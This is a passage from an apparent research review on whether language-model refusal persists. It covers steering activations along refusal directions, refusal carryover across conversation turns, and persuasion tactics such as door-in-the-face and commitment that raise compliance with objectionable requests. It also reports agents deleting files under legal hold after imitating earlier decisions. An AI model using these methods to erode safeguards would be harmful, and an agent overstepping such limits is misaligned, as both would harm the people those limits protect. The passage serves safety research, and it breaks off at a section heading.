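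Layers also seem to correct pushes in some directions less than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, while larger ones had a substantial effect. In all six models they tested, an even mixture of two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, needed a larger rotation to have a substantial effect than either direction alone. Their fitted exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean no difference, implies that the mixture needs a rotation about 5% larger when the two directions are equally sensitive.

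They did not test refusal. But they built their meaningful directions by subtracting average activations, which is also how researchers find the refusal direction. A model may therefore correct a push along the refusal direction slightly less than a push in a mixed direction. If so, tests with random noise would overestimate how robust refusal is.

### How hard one can push

If the model corrects weak pushes and strong ones move the activation out of its normal region, steering should work only at strengths in between. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) measured this range in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They used a known attack to make models answer harmful requests, then pushed the activations towards refusal, setting the strength of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. The table gives the share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmful and the share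 that passed as coherent on a check for repetitive text.

| Strength | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, coherent | Mistral 7B, harmful | Mistral 7B, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | – | 100% | – |
| 0.02 | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 73% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 0% | 68% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

In Llama the push worked at 2% to 5% of the activation's length, and at 10% the replies began to break down. The classifier also counts broken text as harmful, so the 100% figures in the lower rows do not mean that the model complied. In Mistral the push helped only at strengths just below those that broke the text. Each figure comes from 40 prompts, so the ends of the range are approximate.

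The range also depends on how researchers estimate the direction. Bosco and Srinivasan found a wider range when they estimated the direction from what a single layer adds to the activation, rather than from the running total of all the layers so far. Even then, the push had to stay small enough to keep the text coherent.

Pushing further towards refusal can even produce compliance. In Zamba2 7B, which combines attention with another way of carrying information between tokens, a push of 0.2 cut the share of harmful replies from 37% to 2%, but a push of 0.3 raised it to 88%, and nearly all of these replies were coherent. A larger refusal projection therefore doesn't always produce more refusal.

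Bosco and Srinivasan also pushed Zamba2 away from refusal, which bears more directly on erosion. They gave it 60 plainly harmful requests and suppressed a refusal direction carried over from Llama, at increasing strengths. The strengths here are in absolute units. For comparison, the last row shows a smooth curve in which each unit of strength raises the log-odds of a harmful reply by 0.4.

| Strength of suppression | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
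|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, refusal direction | 12% | 13% | 12% | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| Harmful replies, random direction | – | 13% | 15% | 13% | 5% | 25% |
| Smooth curve | 7% | 10% | 14% | 27% | 65% | 90% |

These data can't distinguish a model that corrects weak pushes from one whose refusal rate starts near the flat end of an S-shaped curve. Weak pushes have no effect and stronger ones cause a collapse, as a basin predicts, but the smooth curve, which has no threshold, fits about as well as one could expect with 60 requests. The researchers also scored strengths 8 and 12 with the safety classifier and the others with a simple search for refusal phrases, which makes the shape even harder to determine.

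### Layers are not repeated steps

All of this evidence concerns the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token. An attractor in the strict sense requires the same rule to apply repeatedly, but a forward pass is short, and its rule changes at every layer because each layer has its own weights. The next layers may stretch a region that layers 16 to 19 compress. Such experiments can show at most that disturbed and undisturbed paths move closer together before the pass ends, which fits only a loose sense of "attractor".

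Another reason stability across layers does not imply stability across turns is that the undisturbed path depends on the context. If a long conversation has led a model to comply, the same correction would return a disturbed activation to compliance. Error correction could thus keep each reply closer to what its context would otherwise produce without making refusal last longer. In the one-variable model, k, the influence of past behaviour on the next turn, could have any value, including zero, even if correction within each reply were perfect.

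### Restarting a derailed answer

Generating text is closer to a true repeated process, since the model applies the same weights at every token and adds each token to the context for the next. Models sometimes recover from a push as they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while pushing their activations towards an unrelated concept at every token. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began an answer about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

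Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did both in less than 1% of their answers. Without steering, no model restarted in nearly 8,000 trials. These figures probably understate recovery because they exclude answers that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart.

The push in these trials never stopped, so they were harsher than a test of recovery after a push ends. A control experiment by McKenzie and colleagues comes closer to such a test. They started the model's reply with the beginning of one of its own derailed answers and let it continue without steering. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore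 enough to make the model restart, even if it detects nothing odd in its activations. All of these beginnings came from answers in which the model had already recovered once, so the restart rate for derailed answers in general may be lower.

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement in relevance after a restart. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they had no earlier text to build on, 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 when they were the model's own text after a restart. The rest of the improvement might come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to the steering.

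Correcting an off-topic answer is different from returning to refusal after starting to comply. An answer about body positions plainly fails to address a question about probability, and the question remains in the context as a reminder. A harmful answer does address the question, so it may not look out of place. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful content as an open problem.

### How early a reply commits

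A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more opportunity to change course. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) examined when such models settle on refusing. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and sampled five chains of reasoning per request and five final answers per chain. A scoring model rated each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain of reasoning than among all answers to the same request, so for many requests, whether the model would refuse was not yet settled when it began reasoning.

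To find where a chain of reasoning settles the outcome, the researchers cut chains after each sentence and had the model finish each fragment ten times. They used 32 requests for which different chains led to different outcomes, but any one chain almost always led to the same outcome. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the outcome was often settled after a single sentence.

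Nearly identical opening sentences could lead to very different scores. For one request about identity theft, an opening that presented the crime as something to figure out led to an average score of 0.98 over 15 runs, while one that noted someone was asking about it led to 0.00. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in another model that had learned from the same teacher, so the pattern may have come from the teacher's reasoning.

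Commitment was more gradual in GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the imitating model may have learned the form of deliberation without its function. The two models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference.

The requests were chosen because each chain leads to a consistent outcome on them, so the model should commit somewhere in the chain, but it does so surprisingly early. Small differences at the start grow into opposite outcomes, as one would expect near a boundary between two basins, where chance in the first few words determines which basin the model ends up in.

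But an attractor requires return as well as separation, and the experiment doesn't test return. The first sentence could fix the outcome simply because later sentences follow from it, with nothing to pull the reasoning back if it strayed. To test for return, one could let a reasoning chain commit to refusal, replace a later sentence with one from a chain that ended in compliance, and let the model continue. If the model still refused, and complied only after several replacements, that would be much better evidence of a basin than early commitment is.

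## Whether refusing once makes the next refusal more likely

A model's refusal becomes part of the context for the next request. If this makes another refusal more likely, refusal could sustain itself from turn to turn. Carryover is the effect of a model's behaviour on one turn on its behaviour on the next. Its strength in the one-variable model is k, and that model has two stable states only if k exceeds 2. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure carryover by fitting a simple statistical model to simulated conversations.

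### Conversations made of similar questions

Simhi and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on requests that a model might refuse. The requests came from two collections, Do-Not-Answer and *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). To imitate a conversation that stays on one subject, they ordered each collection by similarity, starting from a random request and repeatedly adding the most similar one not yet used. Each conversation was a run of consecutive requests from this sequence, and the model answered each request with all the earlier requests and replies in its context. They generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and collection.

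Every conversation opened with a planted exchange in which the assistant responded to a request with "I refuse to answer that question." The study therefore has no conversations that started with compliance for comparison. The models always generated the most likely next token, so the same context always produced the same reply.

A program labelled a reply as a refusal if the reply contained any phrase from a list. The list included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also common words such as "don't", which appear in plenty of helpful answers. The program also missed some refusals that used none of the listed phrases, including a reply that described a request to promote a pyramid scheme as disallowed. When the researchers checked 900 labels by hand, 6.5% were wrong, though this check also covered labels for hallucination (stating falsehoods) and sycophancy (deferring to the user's opinion).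 Random errors would make refusal look less persistent than it is, but errors that cluster on certain topics would make it look more persistent.

### A chain with two states

Simhi and colleagues modeled each conversation as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The two states were refusing and complying. On SORRY-Bench, the probability of refusing after a refusal was 0.90, averaged over the three models, and the probability of complying after complying was 0.67.

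The sum of these two probabilities, called the trace, is 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, the model would refuse with the same probability p after either kind of reply, so the two probabilities would be p and 1 − p, and the trace would be 1. The excess over 1, here 0.57, therefore measures how much the previous reply affects the chance of refusal. It equals the probability of refusing after a refusal (0.90) minus the probability of refusing after complying (0.33).

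This memory factor also determines how quickly the effect of a reply fades. If p is the probability of refusing on one turn, the probability on the next is

next p = 0.33 + 0.57 p.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the following refusal rates.

| Turns later | After a refusal | After complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 78% | 72% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |

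Both columns approach 77%, the only rate the rule leaves unchanged. The models actually refused about 73% of the time, so the chain describes the overall rate reasonably well.

A run of refusals ends with probability 0.10 on each turn, so it lasts 10 turns on average, while a run of compliant replies lasts 3. Much of that difference comes from the high refusal rate. A model that refused 77% of requests, regardless of its earlier replies, would still average runs of 4.3 refusals and 1.3 compliant replies. The averages of 10 and 3 are extrapolations, because the conversations stopped at 20 turns, which cut many runs short.

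The results on Do-Not-Answer were almost the same, with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.70 and a trace of 1.59. Refusal had the highest traces in the study. Sycophancy had traces of 1.14 and 1.33 on its two datasets, and hallucination had 1.12 and 1.13. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for sycophancy and hallucination but not refusal, because the companies' filters might have blocked requests before the models answered, so there are no comparable refusal figures for large commercial models.

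### A chain that forgets its start

Even if these probabilities reflect only carryover, they don't describe an attractor. The gap in refusal probability between a conversation where the model has just refused and one where it has just complied shrinks to 0.57 of its size each turn, so it halves in little more than one turn. The effect of the starting state fades in any two-state chain with some chance of leaving each state, though it fades slowly if those chances are small. Like the straight line that Dongre and colleagues fitted, this method would give a single long-run rate even for a model that had two stable ones.

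A chain like this can describe at most a metastable state. The mathematical paper *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains* makes that term more precise by requiring that a system settle within a state much faster than it leaves. A chain with only two labels contains no information about settling. Testing for it would require finer data, such as the probability of refusing at each point within a run of refusals.

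The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain why they sometimes complied after a run of refusals. Only the question and the growing context changed from turn to turn.

The chain allows an estimate of k because it has the same form as the version of the one-variable model that depends only on the last reply. In that version, the log-odds of refusing are h + k after a refusal and h − k after complying. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.33 correspond to log-odds of 2.20 and −0.71, which gives k ≈ 1.45 and h ≈ 0.74. In the version that depends on the general record of replies, a k of 1.45 would be too small for two stable states. This estimate is rough because it uses figures averaged over three models, and a long record of refusals might have more influence than the last reply alone.

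Simhi and colleagues tested whether older replies matter by comparing the probability of refusing after an unbroken run of refusals with the probability after the same run with only the earliest reply changed to a compliant one. The last reply mattered by far the most, but changing the reply two or three turns back still made some difference. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) used the same kind of chain for agreement and disagreement in conversations and found that including the reply before last barely improved its predictions.

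### Similar questions get similar replies

The experiment placed similar questions next to each other, and a model tends to treat similar questions alike. The calculation so far has assumed that the last reply causes the difference in the next one, but the similarity of the questions could also cause it. For example, a model with no memory might always refuse questions about weapons and always answer questions about tax. If the questions came in blocks of about ten on weapons and three on tax, it would produce the same transition probabilities as the real models.

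Economists face the same problem when they ask whether being unemployed one year makes a person more likely to be unemployed the next, because some people are at higher risk every year. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* distinguishes "true state dependence", which is an actual effect of the past, from "spurious" persistence, which comes from lasting differences between individuals. In the refusal experiment, the lasting differences would be between groups of questions.

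The problem may be especially serious for SORRY-Bench. Xie and colleagues built it from only 440 basic requests, each of which they also reworded in 20 ways, such as in slang, as a question or in another language. Simhi and colleagues drew up to 5,000 items from each collection, so their SORRY-Bench sample probably consisted mostly of rewordings, and many neighbouring questions may have been versions of the same request. Neighbours that shared a style but not a topic could also have produced runs, because Xie and colleagues found that wording alone changes how often models comply.

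The apparent influence of older replies doesn't rule this out. If questions come in blocks, a refusal three turns ago is further evidence that the current question belongs to a block the model refuses, even if that earlier refusal has no effect on the model.

Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant controls. In one, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring questions were unrelated. In the other, they compared replies to the same question after a refusal and after a compliant reply. The table gives the memory factor (trace minus 1) for each arrangement.

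| | SORRY-Bench | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar questions together, three models | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled questions, three models | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Same question, different previous reply, Llama only | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Shuffling the questions eliminated most of the persistence. The models still refused about as often on SORRY-Bench, but no longer in long runs. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent context. They may be right, but shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, so it would have broken up the runs even if there had been little carryover to begin with. The result does count against a general refusing mode, in which refusing one request makes a model much more likely to refuse whatever comes next.

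They also mixed two topics within a conversation. When the topics alternated, the results resembled those for shuffled questions. For questions that shared a topic with the previous question but not with the one before that, the results resembled those for similar questions. So the results depend on how similar the last two questions are, as one would expect on either explanation.

Holding the request fixed separates the explanations better. Simhi and colleagues reduced the pool to 200 requests so that the same ones would come up in several conversations. They kept those that had followed a refusal and a compliant reply at least once each. On SORRY-Bench, Llama refused these requests 73% of the time after a refusal and 56% after complying. On Do-Not-Answer, the rates were 88% and 83%. Judging by the main experiment, the published table has its two rows swapped, but the gap between the rates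 is the same either way.

These gaps correspond to a k of about 0.4 on SORRY-Bench and 0.2 on Do-Not-Answer, far below 2. Simhi and colleagues describe the control as consistent with their main results, but this is true only of the effect's direction, not its size. Refusal also no longer has a clear lead over sycophancy, whose memory factors in the same control were 0.20 and 0.13. The comparison with the main experiment is imperfect because Llama may differ from the average of the three models. Still, the control kept only requests whose neighbours Llama sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Many of these were probably borderline, and carryover should be easiest to see on such requests.

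Even the remaining gap might not come from the previous reply. The requests came in a fixed order, so a repeated request probably followed the same request every time, but the length of the conversation before them varied. That variation could have made both replies more likely, or both less likely, to be refusals without the first affecting the second. Experiments that control the earlier reply directly avoid this problem. In one such experiment, from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an unrelated earlier refusal lowered compliance on seven of nine models and raised it on two, compared with no earlier turn.

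In the main conversations, Llama sometimes refused a request in one conversation and complied with it in another. This happened with 9.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests it received more than once and 16.4% of those from Do-Not-Answer. Llama's replies had no randomness, so the context must have caused these changes, but for most requests it made no difference to whether Llama refused. The percentages may be too low, since a request that came up only twice had just one chance to get a different response. Shuffling changed them little, to 7.7% and 17.4%.

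### The angle between refusing and complying

Simhi and colleagues also looked for a counterpart of persistence inside the models. They recorded the activation at the first token of each reply, 85% of the way through the layers. They then averaged the activations separately for refusals and for compliant replies, giving two vectors, a and b, and calculated the angle θ between them from

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

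For refusal, the angle ranged from 34° to 67° across the models and datasets, compared with 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for hallucination. Across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the angle and the trace was 0.78, where 1 means that both measures put the combinations in the same order. The researchers describe the wide gap as a "geometric trap" that confines the model to its current behaviour.

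The shuffled conversations directly test this idea and count against it. The refusal angles hardly changed, ranging from 32° to 69°, while the persistence nearly vanished. A wide angle is therefore not enough to keep a model refusing. The angle appears to measure how differently the model represents the two kinds of reply, regardless of order.

The correlation of 0.78 is also less informative than it looks, because the 18 points cluster by behaviour. Refusal scores high on both measures and hallucination scores low on both, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if the angle is unrelated to persistence within each behaviour. For refusal, the averages on Simhi and colleagues' project page show a slight opposite trend, as SORRY-Bench has a wider angle than Do-Not-Answer (52° against 42°) but a lower trace.

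Refusals may have a wide angle partly because so many begin with the same few words, while true and false answers can begin in many ways. For the same reason, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers, which includes the 85% depth, from their search for a refusal direction. The correlation stayed above 0.60 at the other three depths that Simhi and colleagues tried, so it doesn't depend entirely on using the 85% depth.

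They also measured how far the activation rotates when a model switches between refusing and complying. If it rotates less than the full angle between the average activations for the two behaviours, it may retain a trace of the previous one. The rotation covered 94% of the angle in both directions on SORRY-Bench and 74% to 81% on Do-Not-Answer. Hallucination had the least complete rotations, at 48% to 71%, but also the weakest carryover, which is the opposite of what we would expect if incomplete rotation were a sign of carryover. The shortfall could also arise because models tend to switch on borderline questions, whose activations may already lie between the two averages. Simhi and colleagues call the results mixed and acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between geometry and persistence.

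### Reports of longer-lasting refusal

Two other reports describe refusal that persists or grows over a conversation, but neither isolates the effect of earlier refusals on the model. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* follows one 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. Refusals became more frequent after about turn 30, as questions about the model's provider and policies accumulated. The change in questions could explain the increase, and the researcher chose conversations partly because refusals had built up in them over time.

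*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports a much larger effect. After ChatGPT's web interface refused a request to remove a watermark from a photograph, it also refused 116 of 120 unrelated image requests in the same conversations, compared with none of 40 in conversations without the watermark request. Text requests still succeeded after the refusal. DeVilling suggests that the product may flag the whole session or run a filter over the entire conversation, in which case the software around the model would cause the persistence.

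## How an earlier refusal or acceptance changes the answer to a later request

An experimenter can isolate the effect of an earlier reply by writing it into the context and keeping the final request identical. Such experiments show that earlier replies affect the later answer, but not always in the same direction.

### Planted refusals and acceptances

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3R-Bench, a benchmark built from 150 real questions on the forum Security StackExchange. Three security experts chose 50 benign questions, 50 high-risk ones and 50 ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous questions, the technique has both legitimate and harmful uses, or it is unclear whether the asker has permission.

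Eight models received each ambiguous question on its own, after two planted refusals, and after two planted acceptances. In the planted versions, the user had already asked exactly the same question twice, and the assistant had given the same reply both times. The table shows how often the models complied in full.

| Model | After refusals | Asked directly | After acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 94% | 96% |
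| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40% | 66% | 72% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 66% | 88% |
| GLM-5 | 38% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| All eight | 57.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% |

Earlier refusals lower compliance more reliably than earlier acceptances raise it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 questions, five models and three replies per question, compliance was 93.0% for direct questions, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. Sonnet 4.6 complied less after either refusals or acceptances than when asked directly.

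After the planted refusals, outright refusals rose from 9 to 35 out of 400, and partial answers rose from 76 to 128. Most of the lost compliance therefore became more cautious help, which suggests the models were not simply copying the refusals. The user's behaviour may also have contributed, since someone who keeps repeating a refused question could look suspicious. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the refusals themselves.

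These figures give another estimate of k, the strength of carryover in the one-variable model. If anything short of full compliance counts as refusal, the gap between 57.8% and 81.0% gives a k of about 0.57. That is somewhat higher than the 0.2 to 0.4 from Simhi and colleagues' comparison of repeated questions, but well below the 2 needed for two stable states. Among individual language models, k ranges from −0.2 for Sonnet 4.6 to 1.6 for GLM-5. It can't be calculated for Qwen because of its perfect score after acceptances. Pooling easy and hard questions makes the estimate of k lower than its value for a typical question, so GLM-5's k could be above 1.6 and closer to the threshold.

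Planted refusals barely affected answers to the benign questions. Even after two refusals of the same question, the models complied in 397 of 400 cases. This is compatible with some carryover, because a modest shift in log-odds has little effect on the refusal rate when a request is far from borderline. With a k of 0.57, a refusal rate of 0.5% would rise only to 0.9%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the precedent has to concern the same question. On 20 ambiguous questions, compliance was 42% after refusals of the same question, 68% after acceptances of an unrelated request about resetting a password, and 77% after acceptances of the same question. The comparison included neither an unrelated refusal nor the question asked without any precedent, so it doesn't establish that unrelated acceptances make a model more willing. The gap between 42% and 68% may come mostly from the refusals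 lowering compliance.

### Helping step by step

Another experiment with 3R-Bench found that compliance can be lower after a planted dialogue in which the assistant has already helped. For 75 questions, 25 of each kind, Yang and colleagues planted a dialogue in which the assistant explained the task, assessed whether it was feasible and wrote a limited proof of concept (a small demonstration that a technique works). The user then asked for another proof of concept. Compliance was 57.2%, compared with 74.2% when the user asked the original question directly.

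Most of the fall came from three models. Out of 75 questions, compliant replies fell from 72 to 37 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 67 to 20 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 46 to 15 for MiniMax M2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gave 15 and 7 more compliant replies in the dialogues than to the direct questions. However, the provider had blocked 19 of Sol's direct questions and 10 of Terra's before the models could answer, and it blocked none in the dialogues, which is enough to account for both increases.

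The final request in this experiment differed between the two conditions. The direct question might ask only how something works, whereas the dialogue ends with a request for another working example. Even so, the assistant had been helping throughout the dialogue, and if past behaviour simply carried forward, that should have made it more likely to comply with the final request.

Some models may instead have recognised what the steps added up to. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. However, Yang and colleagues found these references with an unvalidated keyword search. Compliance also fell on benign questions, from 199 to 180 out of 200, so the models may have become warier without identifying any real danger.

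### Asking for less after a refusal

People who have just turned down a large request are often more willing to grant a smaller one. Social psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and in the original field experiment it raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan tried it on nine commercial models, which wrote their own refusals.

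Each of the 60 small requests asked for a single negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The larger version asked the model to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. Jordan measured compliance with the small request under four conditions:

- The user asked it directly.
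- The model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic.
- The model had first received a large request on an unrelated topic, which it usually refused.
- The model had first received the larger version of the same request, which it also usually refused.

Each model received each request ten times per condition. Two models from other companies judged the replies, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed.

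| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
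| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The unrelated requests belong to a separate run, in which the direct rates were within about two points of those shown.

The technique raised compliance by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and by smaller amounts on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. It lowered compliance by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.0 on Haiku 4.5 and 15.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance.

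The harmless question, which served as a control, lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The other columns should be compared with this control. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never complied after either an unrelated refusal or a harmless question, so its low compliance after the refusal is not evidence of strong carryover. Nearly any earlier exchange was enough to stop it from giving an opinion.

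Every model complied more with the small request after a larger version of it, which the models usually refused, than after a harmless question on the same topic, which they answered. This is the opposite of what a pull towards past behaviour predicts. The larger version also makes the small request look modest by contrast, so the difference isn't purely an effect of refusing. Five models still complied more after refusing an unrelated request, which avoids that contrast, than after the harmless question. But that comparison also changes the topic, and the experiment had no unrelated harmless question to correct for this.

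Both judges labelled Opus 5's reply to the larger version a clean refusal in only 57.5% of conversations, and the partial replies often contained much of the ranking already. After a clean refusal, it complied with the small request 42.3% of the time, compared with at least 97% otherwise. Part of this gap is because some topics are easier for the model than others. When Jordan kept only the clean refusals and compared each request with itself, the gain was still 33.7 points, or 27.0 when requests with more clean refusals are given more weight.

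### How far the door-in-the-face result extends

All 60 requests follow one template, and Jordan selected them because Opus 5 had refused each at least once in four attempts. The refusals are also unusual because, in 53 of the 60 cases, Opus 5 refused on the grounds that it didn't know the answer, not that the request was wrong.

Jordan therefore ran a second experiment using requests from ten public benchmarks that each of six models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The technique did not reliably increase any model's compliance. Opus 5, whose compliance had previously increased the most, complied 13.3 percentage points less often, although with only 30 requests this could be chance. The harmless question no longer lowered compliance either, so that effect also depends on the kind of request.

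The difference seems to lie in what the user would receive. Most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send, and a smaller version would still be usable. When Jordan rewrote 265 of these requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. Changing the content of a request therefore had a much larger effect on refusals than changing what came before it.

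### An earlier small commitment

Starting with a small request that the model grants is the reverse of the door-in-the-face technique. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested this as one of seven principles of persuasion, including authority and scarcity. In 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated substances.

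Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment had the largest effect. Compliance was 83% when the conversation already contained an answer to an easier, related question, compared with 47% when the user asked directly. *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reported a larger overall effect on the older GPT-4o mini.

Commitment ranked fifth of the seven principles on Haiku 4.5, where it raised compliance by 15.9 percentage points. Judging from the published averages, Haiku already complied about 82% of the time without it, so there was little room for a larger gain. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general ranking, because the size of each effect depended on how they worded the principle.

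The earlier answer might influence the later one through its content as well as through any commitment, because it puts related technical material into the context and suggests that the topic is acceptable. But such material is probably not enough on its own. In the tests of reciprocity, the user supplied instructions for an easier, related substance, and compliance was only 24% in one version and 31% in the other, though those prompts also differed in wording and format. The scoring also gave partial answers some credit as compliance, so the figures are hard to compare with Jordan's stricter ones.

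In Jordan's experiment, however, the same three models became less compliant after answering a harmless question. An earlier acceptance therefore doesn't always have the same effect. It raised compliance when both requests were of the same sensitive kind, and lowered it when an ordinary factual question came before a more sensitive one.

### Imitation or consistency

One explanation is that a model tends to imitate its earlier replies, as one might expect from a program trained to continue texts. Imitation accounts for the effects of planted refusals in 3R-Bench and of commitment, and for some of the runs of refusals that Simhi and colleagues modelled as a Markov chain. It also fits *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), which reports that refusals inserted into a jailbreak dialogue lower later compliance.

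The best evidence for imitation comes from a different kind of task. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a queue of ten items to process, such as old files to delete. The third file was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted, so deleting it was right either way. The seventh was under a legal hold, so deleting it was wrong.

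All 13 open models wrongly processed the seventh item more often after a file with a lifted hold, both in this task and in two similar ones. The error rate rose from 5.5% to 52.9% in the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, but only from zero to 0.3% in Seed-OSS-36B. When Tian and colleagues edited the record to show the model skipping the third item, the models became more likely to skip the seventh. The same edit had only about a fifth of the effect when the third item was ordinary, so models mainly imitate what they did with similar items.

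This result is hard to explain as the models staying consistent with the reasons for the earlier decision. The earlier file was deleted because its hold had been lifted, and that reason did not apply to the later file. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status next to it, the effect shrank by at least 87%. The models apparently repeated the earlier decision without checking whether the reason for it still applied.

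Other results show that imitation is more than copying text, because it depends on whose answer the model takes the text to be. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B factual questions with two options and then gave it a chance to revise its answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the researchers attributed the same answer to another model, showing it made no difference.

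Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the model's first answer to very easy questions with a wrong one, and the model corrected it 74.5% of the time. Similarly, on the benign questions in 3R-Bench, models abandoned planted refusals that made little sense. In both experiments, an earlier position mattered most when the right response was uncertain.

Cases where a model helps first and then refuses are harder to explain by imitation. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that seven models were more likely to avoid a harmful action after completing up to 20 ordinary tasks. The effect remained when the researchers replaced the models' replies with short agreeable messages, so it came mainly from the users' requests. The harmless question in Jordan's experiment had a similar effect.

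Jordan proposes that models stay consistent with the scope of their own refusals. A model that declines to rank every airline because it can't know the true order can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write something because the text would do harm, the same objection applies to a shorter version. This would explain why the technique worked on requests for opinions and failed on requests for usable material. It also fits the finding that all nine models complied more often after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated request, although on two models the difference could be chance.

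The consistency account is weakest on refusals of unrelated requests, which raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 but lowered it by 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5. Jordan treats this as a separate response that differs by model family, so consistency doesn't explain why the effect changes direction between models.

None of these experiments directly tested whether models imitate an earlier refusal or respond to the reason given for it. An experimenter could plant two refusals of equal length that differ only in the stated reason, one citing danger and the other a lack of information. The same request would follow each refusal, and only one of the reasons would apply to it. Both refusals should lower compliance about equally if models imitate their earlier behaviour, but the refusal whose reason applies should lower it more if the stated reason matters.

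### When the sign differs between models

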